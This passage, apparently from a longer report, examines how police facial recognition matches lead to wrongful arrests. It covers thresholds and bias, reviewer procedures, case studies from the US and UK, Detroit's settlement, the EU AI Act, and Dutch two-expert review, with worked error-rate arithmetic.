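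Nobody knows how many police searches lost the right person when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. In the laboratory, the same change lost only about seven in every 100 correct matches. The much larger fall in possible matches from police searches could mean that many of the old lists contained only strangers. It could also mean that offenders score lower when the probe image comes from CCTV. The council could have investigated by searching with images from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the offender dropped off the list.

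Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if police accept its biases. The evidence doesn't settle that question, because a better algorithm might find as many offenders with fewer false positives. But it shows that the council accepted a known bias without establishing how many correct leads it gained by doing so.

The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reached 99 per cent, and at those settings searches for black women often returned strangers. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

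The government's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer both look at every potential match. The laboratory didn't test whether they catch mistakes, because it excluded human review from its study. The Australian reviewers had similar experience of reading candidate lists and were wrong about half the time, so the government would need evidence that police operators do much better.

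The Home Office also says police have reissued training and guidance. Biometric Update reports that in a later Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not remember any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, and they may not be typical.

Other public bodies were less reassured. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until the week before publication. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Adams reports that it knew of no one harmed by the bias but attributed this more to luck than design. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, has since found in *Police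 forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that forces have taken steps to deal with the bias but need to do more to prevent wrongful arrests.

The government has chosen Idemia's algorithm to replace Cognitec's. It expected to introduce the new algorithm in 2026 but now plans to make it available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Big Brother Watch objects that police are still using Cognitec's algorithm at biased settings.

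The Home Office says that police can use the new algorithm at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups. The laboratory also found settings at which the old algorithm showed no significant differences in false positives, but forces rejected a higher threshold because they wanted more leads. The new algorithm will solve the problem only if it finds enough offenders at a fair setting that police keep using that setting.

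### Ways of working through a list

A longer list gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each stranger. The chance of at least one wrong match is about 10 per cent on a list of ten and 87 per cent on a list of 200. The second figure is probably too high, because faces further down the list should look less like the suspect. But Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list.

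A short list should be enough when the probe image is clear, since the right person will nearly always be near the top if the gallery includes them. They may be much further down if the image is poor. South Wales operators once accepted a candidate ranked 197th. But a poor image also gives the reviewer less detail for ruling out 200 strangers. A sensible compromise is to start with about ten faces and go further only if the probe image shows something distinctive, such as a scar or an unusual ear.

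Hiding the scores would prevent them from influencing the reviewer's first judgement. Even randomly assigned scores swayed Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers. Because the order of the list also reveals which face the software scored highest, a force that hides the scores should shuffle the candidates too. But hiding the scores removes a useful warning, since a low top score can suggest that the right person isn't in the gallery. The reviewer could record an opinion, then see the scores and note any change of mind.

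Comparing faces feature by feature takes longer than relying on an overall impression, and is most worthwhile when the image shows the features clearly. According to the Australian research, specialist examiners have their biggest advantage with good images and more time. An overall impression is enough to discard a candidate who is obviously the wrong age. For the remaining candidates, the reviewer should look mainly for differences, because the software selected these faces for their similarity. A different ear shape is strong evidence against a match, while a different beard or hairline may only mean that time has passed.

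The reviewer also needs to be free to reject the whole list. South Wales operators could do this under code AFR2, but the code covered both "none of these is him" and "the picture is too poor to tell". A detective needs to know which the reviewer meant, because only a confident rejection is some evidence that the suspect isn't on the list. Neither result clears a candidate whom the police suspect for other reasons, since even the specialist examiners missed people who were on the list.

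A force can unintentionally discourage "no match" answers. Davies and colleagues treated the rising share of accepted candidates as an improvement in the system. If a manager judged operators by that figure, they would have a reason to accept a candidate from every list.

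## From candidate to arrest

When a reviewer accepts a face from the candidate list, the detective on the case receives a name. The match is only a lead, so the detective has to find more evidence to justify an arrest. Officers in England and Wales need reasonable suspicion, while those in the United States need probable cause, meaning enough evidence for a sensible person to believe that the suspect committed the crime.

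The detective often asks somebody else to look at the face. A better check is evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone records, bank records, fingerprints or the offender's height. Two people who look alike are rarely in the same place at the same time, so this evidence can expose a wrong match.

### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

A security camera in a Detroit shop filmed a man stealing watches. Michigan's facial recognition software returned hundreds of photographs, and a trained state image examiner picked Robert Williams. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her testimony that she matched the growth of his facial hair, his lips and the thickness of his cheeks, but Williams was not the thief. Among hundreds of similar faces, she could probably have found one that shared several features with the thief even if the thief's own photograph wasn't there.

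Detroit detectives then put Robert Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a witness. A New York Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Algorithm leads to arrest of the wrong person* (2020) points out that they might instead have looked for location data from his phone or evidence that he owned the thief's clothes. A magistrate issued an arrest warrant, and in January 2020 officers handcuffed him outside his home. The county prosecutor later dismissed the case. The investigators seem to have relied on the examiner, although the Michigan State Police say they count on investigators to corroborate every lead.

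In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Robert Williams, says in a summary (ACLU, 2024) that police had searched with security footage or a similarly poor image and then put the software's candidate in a line-up, as in the city's other known cases. A detective could have asked the victim whether the carjacker was heavily pregnant. Prosecutors eventually dropped this case too.

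By the time police arrested Woodruff, the department had a facial recognition policy that required three independent sign-offs, according to its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The policy also said that a match could not be the only basis for an arrest. Metro Times reports that both of the city's known wrongful arrests other than Robert Williams's happened under the newer rules, but this seems to be true only of Woodruff's, because police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, six months before Williams. The rule against relying only on a match did not help Woodruff much, because a detective with a witness's identification could say that the arrest didn't rest on the match alone.

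### Trevis Williams

On 10 February 2025, a woman cleaning a Manhattan apartment building saw a delivery man exposing himself. She told police that he was about 5 feet 6 inches tall and seemed to weigh about 160 pounds. In April, police arrested Trevis Williams, who was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds.

The New York Police Department's Facial Identification Section, which normally runs these searches, found no match for the probe image, a still from surveillance video. A few hours later, the same detective recorded a possible match from a different unit, in the Intelligence Division, according to *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the Legal Aid Society, whose public defenders represented Trevis Williams. They don't know whether the second unit edited the picture or searched other photographs. The first unit was right not to match Williams,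 but the search continued.

The examiner warned in the report that the man was only a "possible match" and that this was "not probable cause to arrest". Investigators showed the woman his photograph with those of five other black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and she chose him. Photographs of faces don't show height, so the line-up left out the part of her description that would most clearly have ruled him out. She had seen the offender around the building before, which should have made her identification more reliable than most.

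The New York Times' *How the N.Y.P.D.'s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man* (2025) reports that when a detective asked Trevis Williams what his employment records would show, Williams urged him to look them up. Police charged him the next day. They never asked Amazon, although the woman in the case believed that the man they were looking for made deliveries for the company. Amazon says it would have cooperated. Williams's lawyers found phone records that placed him about 12 miles away, but the case ended in July before they had to present them.

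A police spokesman said the woman's identification had provided probable cause, and that it was "factually inaccurate" to say the department had made false arrests based on the technology. By this reasoning, a mistaken match no longer counts as a facial recognition error once a witness identifies the same wrong person.

### Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman used stolen identities to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. West Fargo police took the photograph from a fake identity card that a suspect had used and searched for it with software from Clearview AI, which has collected billions of pictures from the internet. The software returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee, as a possible match.

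West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief acknowledged the mistake in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) and pointed out that someone who uses a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. Even a perfect match would therefore have shown only whose face was on the card.

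Police can arrest the wrong person even when the facial recognition match is correct, as happened to Jason Vernau in Miami in 2024. The software correctly identified him in a bank's footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He had cashed a legitimate cheque on the same day as a fraud, and checking the time of his transaction would have revealed the mistake.

West Fargo detectives had the same lead on Lipps and decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. Fargo police sent their case to the prosecutor's office, and a judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025. Officers arrested Lipps two weeks later. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where her lawyer obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges just before Christmas, after she had spent more than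 five months in custody. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* quotes the police chief as saying that his officers took "additional investigative steps independent of AI", but finds it unclear what other evidence linked Lipps to the thefts. Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. They deny breaking the law or relying on facial recognition alone, though the city admits that it had no written policy and no in-house training on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

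### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police wanted him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. A search of the Police National Database had matched CCTV footage of the burglar to a custody photograph of Choudhury taken in 2021, after an arrest that led to no further action.

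Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but the officers still took him into custody. He says the burglar looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair, while he has a beard. The old photograph showed him at about 21, when he may have looked more like the burglar than he did at his arrest. His solicitor, who is bringing a claim against the police, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that they should have allowed for his having aged.

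Thames Valley Police admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software. But the force denies that the arrest was unlawful, saying that the investigating officers had also judged by eye that he matched the man in the footage. The human check therefore failed to catch the error. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him that night could tell from the pictures that he was not the burglar. He went home at 2am, after almost ten hours in custody, as Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

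The officers at his door were acting for another force and may have known little about the strength of the match. They could still have passed on his alibi to Thames Valley detectives before locking him up. Living 100 miles away was a good reason to check where he had been, even though it didn't clear him.

### How a lead loses its warnings

A supervisor, prosecutor or judge can also stop an arrest, but they usually know only what the detective has written. In the complaint against Christopher Gatlin, who was arrested in St. Louis in 2021, police wrote that he "has been identified," without explaining how. Robert Williams alleged in his lawsuit that the detective in his case had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application.

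The warnings can disappear even before a detective receives the lead. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman the ACLU represents. Someone had impersonated bank customers and withdrawn money in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and one of them replied with Williams's name after a facial recognition search.

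The bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. This made a single match of unknown quality look as if a person had recognized her and a police investigation supported it. Detectives compared the pictures and thought the two women looked similar. Williams spent six months in jail, although she said she had never been to Maryland.

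A supervisor can test a case by crossing out everything that depends on the suspect's face and seeing what remains. In the cases of Kimberlee Williams and Choudhury, very little would have remained. A judge can use the same test to decide what to ask for in a warrant application.

### Why a witness may repeat the software's mistake

A line-up is not a fully independent check on a facial recognition match, even though the witness saw the crime. The software chose the suspect because he looks like the offender, so even an innocent suspect is likely to resemble the person the witness remembers. The other people in the line-up, known as fillers, may share only his race, hair and build. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post that witnesses will of course pick the suspect, and that police may in effect be tricking them.

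Suppose police hold 100 line-ups, 60 with a guilty suspect and 40 with an innocent one. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time if police found him through something other than his appearance, such as a car registration, but 40 per cent of the time if software chose him as a lookalike.

| | Suspects found in other ways | Suspects found by software |
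|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked, out of 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Innocent suspects picked, out of 40 | 2 | 16 |
| Share of picked suspects who are guilty | 95% | 69% |

In this example, which uses invented rates, 60 per cent of suspects are guilty before a witness is asked to identify anyone. When a witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 95 per cent for suspects found in other ways, but only to 69 per cent for those found by facial recognition software. The software-found suspects picked by witnesses include 16 innocent people. If police then checked phone and bank records and cleared 12 of them without clearing anyone guilty, 36 of the remaining 40 suspects, or 90 per cent, would be guilty.

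Police could make the line-up fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the offender as the suspect does. An innocent suspect would then stand out less, but witnesses would also find it harder to pick out a guilty one.

Officers can make matters worse by steering the witness. In Gatlin's case, police had searched with a blurred picture of a man whose hood and surgical mask partly covered his face. The victim, a security guard with a brain injury from the attack, said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then hesitated between the two. A detective asked him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin.

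The identification was the only evidence against Gatlin when police filed their complaint. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024, a judge watched the video of the line-up and immediately excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case. Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom American police wrongfully arrested after line-ups built around a software match.

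### What The Washington Post found

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases that led to arrests, but only 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

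The investigation shows that departments in many places ignored the warning that a match is only a lead, but not how often they did so. It counts departments, so one that made a single uncorroborated arrest counts the same as one that made dozens. The 23 departments with clear records are also not a random sample. If none of the 17 departments with unclear records had made an uncorroborated arrest, the share of departments that did would fall from 65 per cent to 38 per cent (15 of 40). If all 17 had, it would rise to 80 per cent.

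An uncorroborated arrest isn't necessarily mistaken. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared. The local prosecutor said officers should be allowed to use common sense when judging whether two pictures show the same person. Most people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces, so relying on common sense gives an innocent lookalike little protection.

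The reporters also found eight people, including Vernau, whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. Police had not independently connected any of them to the crime. Basic checks would probably have cleared most of them. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else.

### Detroit's settlement

In 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The agreement is part of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Several of its rules address mistakes in the earlier cases.

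| Detroit's rule | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Police may search only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion | Police could not have searched for a shoplifter and found Robert Williams |
| Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead | Another examiner might have rejected Robert Williams, though three sign-offs did not protect Woodruff |
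| Police need an independent, reliable reason before they put a suspect in a line-up | The witnesses might never have seen either suspect's photograph |
| A match and a line-up together cannot justify an arrest or a warrant request | Detectives would have needed other evidence, such as phone data or DNA |
| The report on the lead must accompany any warrant request | The magistrate would have seen the warnings about the match |

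The report on the lead must include the original probe image, any edited version and anything that makes the picture less reliable. It must also give the date of the suspect's photograph and say how many other photographs of the suspect are in the gallery. If the gallery holds ten and the search returns only one, a judge has some reason to doubt the match.

Witnesses must not learn that facial recognition produced the lead, and the line-up must not include the photograph that the search returned. Only an eyewitness may view the line-up, because someone who saw only the footage would be repeating the examiner's comparison. Officers who break the facial recognition rules can lose their jobs.

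There is little evidence yet of how well these rules work. Three of the 14 wrongful arrests on Yu and Wessler's list took place in Detroit, the last in February 2023. The lack of later Detroit cases on the list is encouraging, but wrongful arrests can take years to become public. Police in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams in 2021, and the ACLU took up her case with Maryland police about five years later. Detroit also changed its line-up and facial recognition policies after Woodruff's arrest, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, so any improvement may have begun before the settlement.

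The settlement also required the department to audit every arrest or warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported each arrest or warrant, and the department had to tell prosecutors about any that lacked it. Repeating the audit for later cases would show whether detectives now gather more evidence before an arrest.

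Indiana has a similar protection in state law. Maryland requires additional, independently obtained evidence, and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to make clear that a line-up doesn't count as such evidence. New York police have no rule requiring more evidence before a line-up.

After the Lipps case became public, the Fargo Police Department adopted *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which requires a supervisor to confirm that independent evidence supports a match before the case goes to a prosecutor. The policy also bans searches by other local police departments, such as West Fargo's. But West Fargo's detectives had handled the lead on Lipps more cautiously than Fargo's, so the supervisor's check will probably matter more than the ban.

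### How many arrests go wrong

Police argue that facial recognition solves serious crimes, including rapes and murders in New York, and that known mistakes are rare. Federal investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then collected phone locations and social media posts. The whole investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions. This case suggests that police can require corroboration and still benefit from the software.

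Known errors are few compared with the number of searches, but dividing one by the other would not produce a meaningful error rate. New York police alone run thousands of searches a year, while Garvie, now at the Policing Project, counts at least 16 wrongful arrests nationwide, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on a Fox News report.

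Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches American police run. Most departments don't have to report using the technology, and few keep records. Hundreds of departments in Michigan and Florida can use statewide systems, but the number that do is unknown. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its software, but it has not publicly named most of them. Many searches produce no suspect, so the number of arrests that follow a match would be a better basis for comparison. However, New York police do not tally the technology's successes and failures.

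The count of errors is just as unreliable. When The Washington Post investigated, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition. Choudhury learned about the match only after he complained about his arrest. Someone who never learns of a match can't report it as the cause of a wrongful arrest, and an innocent person who accepts a plea deal may not appear in the figures.

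Even a known wrongful arrest can be hard to classify. In Minnesota, police held Kylese Perryman for five days over a carjacking and robberies he did not commit. The ACLU said facial recognition led to his arrest, but the county said the images were too unclear for the software, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023). Vernau is on The Washington Post's list but not the ACLU's, perhaps because the software matched him correctly.

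There could therefore be many more wrongful arrests than the few that are publicly known. If police made 5,000 arrests a year after facial recognition matches and 2 per cent were wrong, they would arrest 100 innocent people. If newspapers reported only one in 50 of those cases, the public would learn of two a year.

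## Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer does not always catch the first one's mistakes. Detroit's police already required three sign-offs on a facial recognition lead when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, and the officers investigating Alvi Choudhury looked at the footage themselves and agreed with the match. How much another reviewer helps depends on what that person knows beforehand and on what happens when the reviewers disagree.

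### The European Union's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act will in principle require two reviewers. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026).

The rule covers remote biometric identification systems. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This includes live cameras and retrospective searches. One of the Commission's examples is a search for a suspected burglar using an image from a private CCTV camera. The rule does not cover an officer who checks someone's fingerprint against the one stored on that person's identity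 card.

The police may be exempt from the rule, which does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament may be able to grant this exemption, but a police force can't exempt itself just because two checks are inconvenient.

Article 14 also leaves open how separate the two checks must be. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 does not expressly bar the second person from seeing the first person's answer.

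The requirement will not apply until 2 December 2027, under the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European police force could therefore keep using its existing software for almost four more years before it has to comply. The Act does not bind British police.

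Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets further rules for retrospective searches. Police who use facial recognition for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and can be reviewed by a court. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

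Police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This seems to cover an ordinary search for an unknown thief on CCTV, so many searches may be exempt. When authorisation is required, the authority decides only whether police may search and does not judge whether two faces match. Police must also record each use in the case file and report on their searches every year. They must never take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, and this rule has no exception for cases where a country considers it disproportionate.

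### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a reviewer accepts 30 per cent of wrong matches and 90 per cent of correct ones. If a second reviewer of equal ability decides independently, and police act only on matches that both accept, the share of wrong matches that get through falls to 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). The share of correct matches that get through also falls, to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Reviewers then reject 19 per cent of correct matches instead of 10 per cent, so police miss nearly twice as many of the people they are looking for.

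A second reviewer helps much less if they tend to go along with the first. If the first reviewer accepts 30 per cent of wrong matches and the second endorses 80 per cent of those, 24 per cent get through. A third reviewer who also endorses 80 per cent of what reaches them would reduce this only to about 19 per cent, whereas three independent reviewers who each accept 30 per cent of wrong matches would let through fewer than 3 per cent.

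The rule for settling disagreements matters just as much.

| Arrangement | Wrong matches accepted | Correct matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Two independent reviewers, and both must accept | 9% | 81% |
| Two independent reviewers, and either can accept | 51% | 99% |
| Two independent reviewers, with a third settling disagreements | 22% | 97% |
| Two independent reviewers, with their ratings averaged | 9% | 89% |

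In the London van, officers who disagreed about a match tried to stop the person, so a second opinion worked like the third row of the table. A third independent reviewer improves both results compared with one reviewer, but catches far fewer wrong matches than using two reviewers and requiring both to accept.

The last row assumes that reviewers rate their confidence instead of only answering yes or no. The measure of sensitivity used in the face-matching experiments, *d′*, is about 1.81 for one of these reviewers. If their ratings follow bell curves of equal width and their errors are independent, averaging two ratings multiplies *d′* by the square root of two:

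*d′* = 1.81 × √2 ≈ 2.55

A force could then set the required average so that 9 per cent of wrong matches passed, and it would keep 89 per cent of correct ones. Averaging does better than requiring both reviewers to say yes because one reviewer's strong confidence can outweigh the other's slight doubt. A single reviewer told to be stricter would have to reject about a third of correct matches to accept only 9 per cent of wrong ones.

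All these figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely even if they never speak. Some strangers look so alike that almost anyone would confuse them. Suppose 25 of every 100 wrong matches are such lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 90 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of the other 75. Each reviewer still accepts 30 per cent overall, but the pair together accept 21 per cent, rather than the 9 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Facial recognition software selects people for their likeness, so the real figure could be closer to 21 per cent.

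### Making the second opinion independent

Hiding the first reviewer's answer is the surest way to keep it from influencing the second reviewer. Howard and colleagues found that even an unknown person's answer swayed their volunteers.

The effect was much weaker than the 80 per cent endorsement in the example above. Volunteers who saw no answer accepted 19 per cent of mismatches, and those who read "same person" accepted 25 per cent. If every pair were equally difficult, two reviewers with these error rates would together let through just under 5 per cent of mismatches when the second saw the first's answer, compared with just under 4 per cent when neither saw the other's. But the volunteers had no reason to respect the unknown person's judgement. An officer checking the work of an experienced colleague, or of a sergeant who writes her appraisal, may find it harder to disagree.

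Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second doesn't help much if both see the same high similarity score or know that the candidate lives near the crime scene. Either piece of information can push both reviewers towards accepting the match, making their agreement look independent when it isn't.

It is hard to hide from a second reviewer that somebody has already proposed a match. If they receive only pairs that the first reviewer accepted, they can infer the first reviewer's decision. A force could mix in pairs that it knows show different people, so that reviewers could not assume a colleague had approved each pair. This adds work, and reviewers would notice if the faces in the added pairs were too easy to tell apart.

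Finally, the second reviewer must be able to reject a match without having to prove that the faces differ. If a supervisor asks for reasons only when someone rejects a match, accepting becomes easier. Asking both reviewers to record the features that led to their decision, whether they accept or reject the match, would remove that incentive.

### How the Dutch police do it

The Dutch national police use a much more careful procedure for retrospective searches. The force's guide to comparing faces, *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (Politie, 2024), explains how experts at its Centre for Biometrics use CATCH, the national search system. The centre tests applicants' aptitude for comparing images before it hires them, then trains them under supervision.

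An expert first decides whether the probe image is good enough, and consults another expert if in doubt. The expert then loads the image and can correct the software's reading of it, such as the position of the eyes, before running the search. The candidate list shows only faces and reference numbers, so the expert does not immediately see names, dates and countries of birth, addresses or arrest details.

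If the expert finds no possible match, a second expert repeats the procedure without using the first expert's data or assessments. If the expert finds a possible match, two other experts compare the pair independently. The person who did the search cannot be one of them.

Each of these two experts fills in a form, marking facial features as corresponding, not visible, different, explainably different or strongly distinctive. They then choose one of five conclusions. The strongest conclusion in favour of a match is "many indications" that the faces belong to the same person, so the experts do not declare an identification even when both are certain.

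When their conclusions differ only slightly, fixed rules decide the result.

| One expert's conclusion | The other's conclusion | Joint conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Many indications of the same person | Indications of the same person | Indications of the same person |
| Indications of the same person | Can't confirm or rule out | Can't confirm or rule out |
| Indications of the same person | Many indications of different people | Can't confirm or rule out |
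| Many indications of different people | Can't confirm or rule out | Can't confirm or rule out |
| Can't confirm or rule out | Images not good enough | Images not good enough |

If the Dutch experts' conclusions are further apart, a manager or leading specialist checks whether someone made a procedural mistake. If so, two new experts start again. If not, the manager or specialist records the most cautious conclusion, so disagreement between the experts weakens the lead.

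The procedure uses a second expert differently at each stage. During the search, either expert can put a candidate forward, which helps the police find people. Both experts' opinions count in the comparison, and doubts weaken the conclusion, which helps protect the innocent. Suppose one expert finds the right person on 70 per cent of the lists that contain him. A second independent search would raise this to 91 per cent. If two more experts then had to agree on each match, and each accepted 90 per cent of correct matches, the police would still identify the right person on about 74 per cent of those lists, slightly more than with a single search alone.

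The experts' independence is still limited because those comparing the pair know that somebody thought the faces might match, and because all the experts work for the same centre and have the same training. The comparison produces only a lead, which the police may not use as direct evidence.

In 2023, Dutch investigators submitted 1,693 images, according to Politie's *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*. The experts rejected 660 as unsuitable, recognised someone in 424 and recognised nobody in the other 609. At least three experts reviewed each recognition and two reviewed each search that found nobody, so the work required about 2,500 reviews, compared with 1,033 if one expert had reviewed each usable image.

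The experts still find matches under this procedure. They recognised someone in 21 per cent of usable Dutch images in 2022 and 41 per cent in 2023. The share reached 56 per cent in 2024, according to *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten* in the trade magazine Security Management. As in South Wales, the rise has several possible explanations, and the figures don't measure how often the experts were right.

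### South Wales and the *Bridges* judgment

South Wales Police also had two people decide on a live match, but in sequence. An operator accepted the alert, then an officer in the street decided whether to act on it. The officer could see the person, which the operator usually couldn't, but knew that the software had flagged a match and a colleague had accepted it. Under this arrangement, officers at the Six Nations rugby still stopped at least seven people who turned out not to be on the watchlist.

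In the *Bridges* case, the force relied partly on these human checks to answer a complaint about possible bias in the software under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate. The High Court had called the operator's review "an important failsafe". The Court of Appeal accepted that two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act before police stopped anyone, but held that this was not enough to satisfy the duty.

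The judges gave three reasons. First, the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions, so the body must still investigate the risk even if it has a safeguard against bad outcomes. Second, people make mistakes when identifying strangers, as criminal courts warn juries. Third, the human checks did not address the main complaint, that the force had never found out whether its software was biased.

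The force had offered as evidence a review of 290 alerts by one of its officers, Dominic Edgell. He saw no bias, although 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. Many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist entries that the software confused with other faces. Nearly all the people in both the true and false alerts were white. But the system immediately deleted almost all the data on people who walked past, so Edgell couldn't know everyone's sex or ethnicity, and his figures could not show whether some groups faced a higher risk of a false alert.

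The manufacturer would not disclose its training data either. The judges thought its commercial reasons might be understandable, but said those reasons did not excuse the force from its own duty. They did not find that the software was biased or decide how many errors two people would catch.

A second reviewer can reduce wrongful stops without making them less unequal between groups. Suppose software wrongly matches 100 people from one group and 200 from another group of the same size. If two independent reviewers each accept 30 per cent of wrong matches, both will accept nine people from the first group and 18 from the second, who then face a stop. Far fewer people are wrongly stopped, but someone in the second group is still twice as likely to be among them. If both reviewers are worse at telling apart faces from that group, that ratio rises.

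### Live alerts

Two reviewers need not take much longer than one. Two operators could look at the same alert on separate screens and each press a button without speaking. The system would wait only for the slower answer, though even a few seconds matter when the street team is standing just past the cameras. There would rarely be time for a third person to settle a disagreement.

Today's settings produce few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police recorded 13 among 2,372 alerts in the first eight months of 2026. If one reviewer accepted 30 per cent of false alerts and 90 per cent of correct ones, officers would set out to stop about four wrong people and let about 236 people on the watchlist go. If two independent reviewers with the same acceptance rates both had to accept an alert, officers would set out to stop about one wrong person and let about 448 people on the watchlist go. Adding the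 second reviewer would therefore prevent about three mistaken stops but lose more than 200 additional correct matches.

London's officers probably reject far fewer correct alerts than this, so the real loss would be smaller. But each deployment produces only about ten alerts, so a second operator would spend most of the day waiting.

The balance was different in the 2018 and 2019 trials, when officers checked the identity of 22 people and 14 were the wrong person. A second reviewer with the same assumed ability might have prevented about ten of those 14 checks and wrongly rejected about one of the eight correct matches. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the first reviewers had already accepted most of these matches, which may have been harder to judge than average. Still, it suggests that forces should decide whether to add a second reviewer based on how many of their alerts are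 wrong.

A second reviewer would be more useful to a force that lowered its threshold in an emergency. But the force might be least willing to let one doubtful reviewer prevent a stop when it is looking for an armed attacker. A reasonable compromise would be for officers to approach the person directly if both reviewers accept the match. If the reviewers disagree, officers could watch the person while looking for other evidence to confirm or rule out the match.

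### Retrospective searches

The case for a second reviewer is much stronger after a crime, when there is usually time for another review and a wrong lead can put someone in jail for months. Suppose a search unit considers 200 possible matches, half of them wrong. With the same assumed rates, one reviewer would pass on 90 correct leads and 30 wrong ones. If two independent reviewers both had to accept a match, they would pass on 81 correct leads and nine wrong ones. The share of leads that were correct would rise from 75 to 90 per cent, but the police would lose leads to nine offenders whom they might have found.

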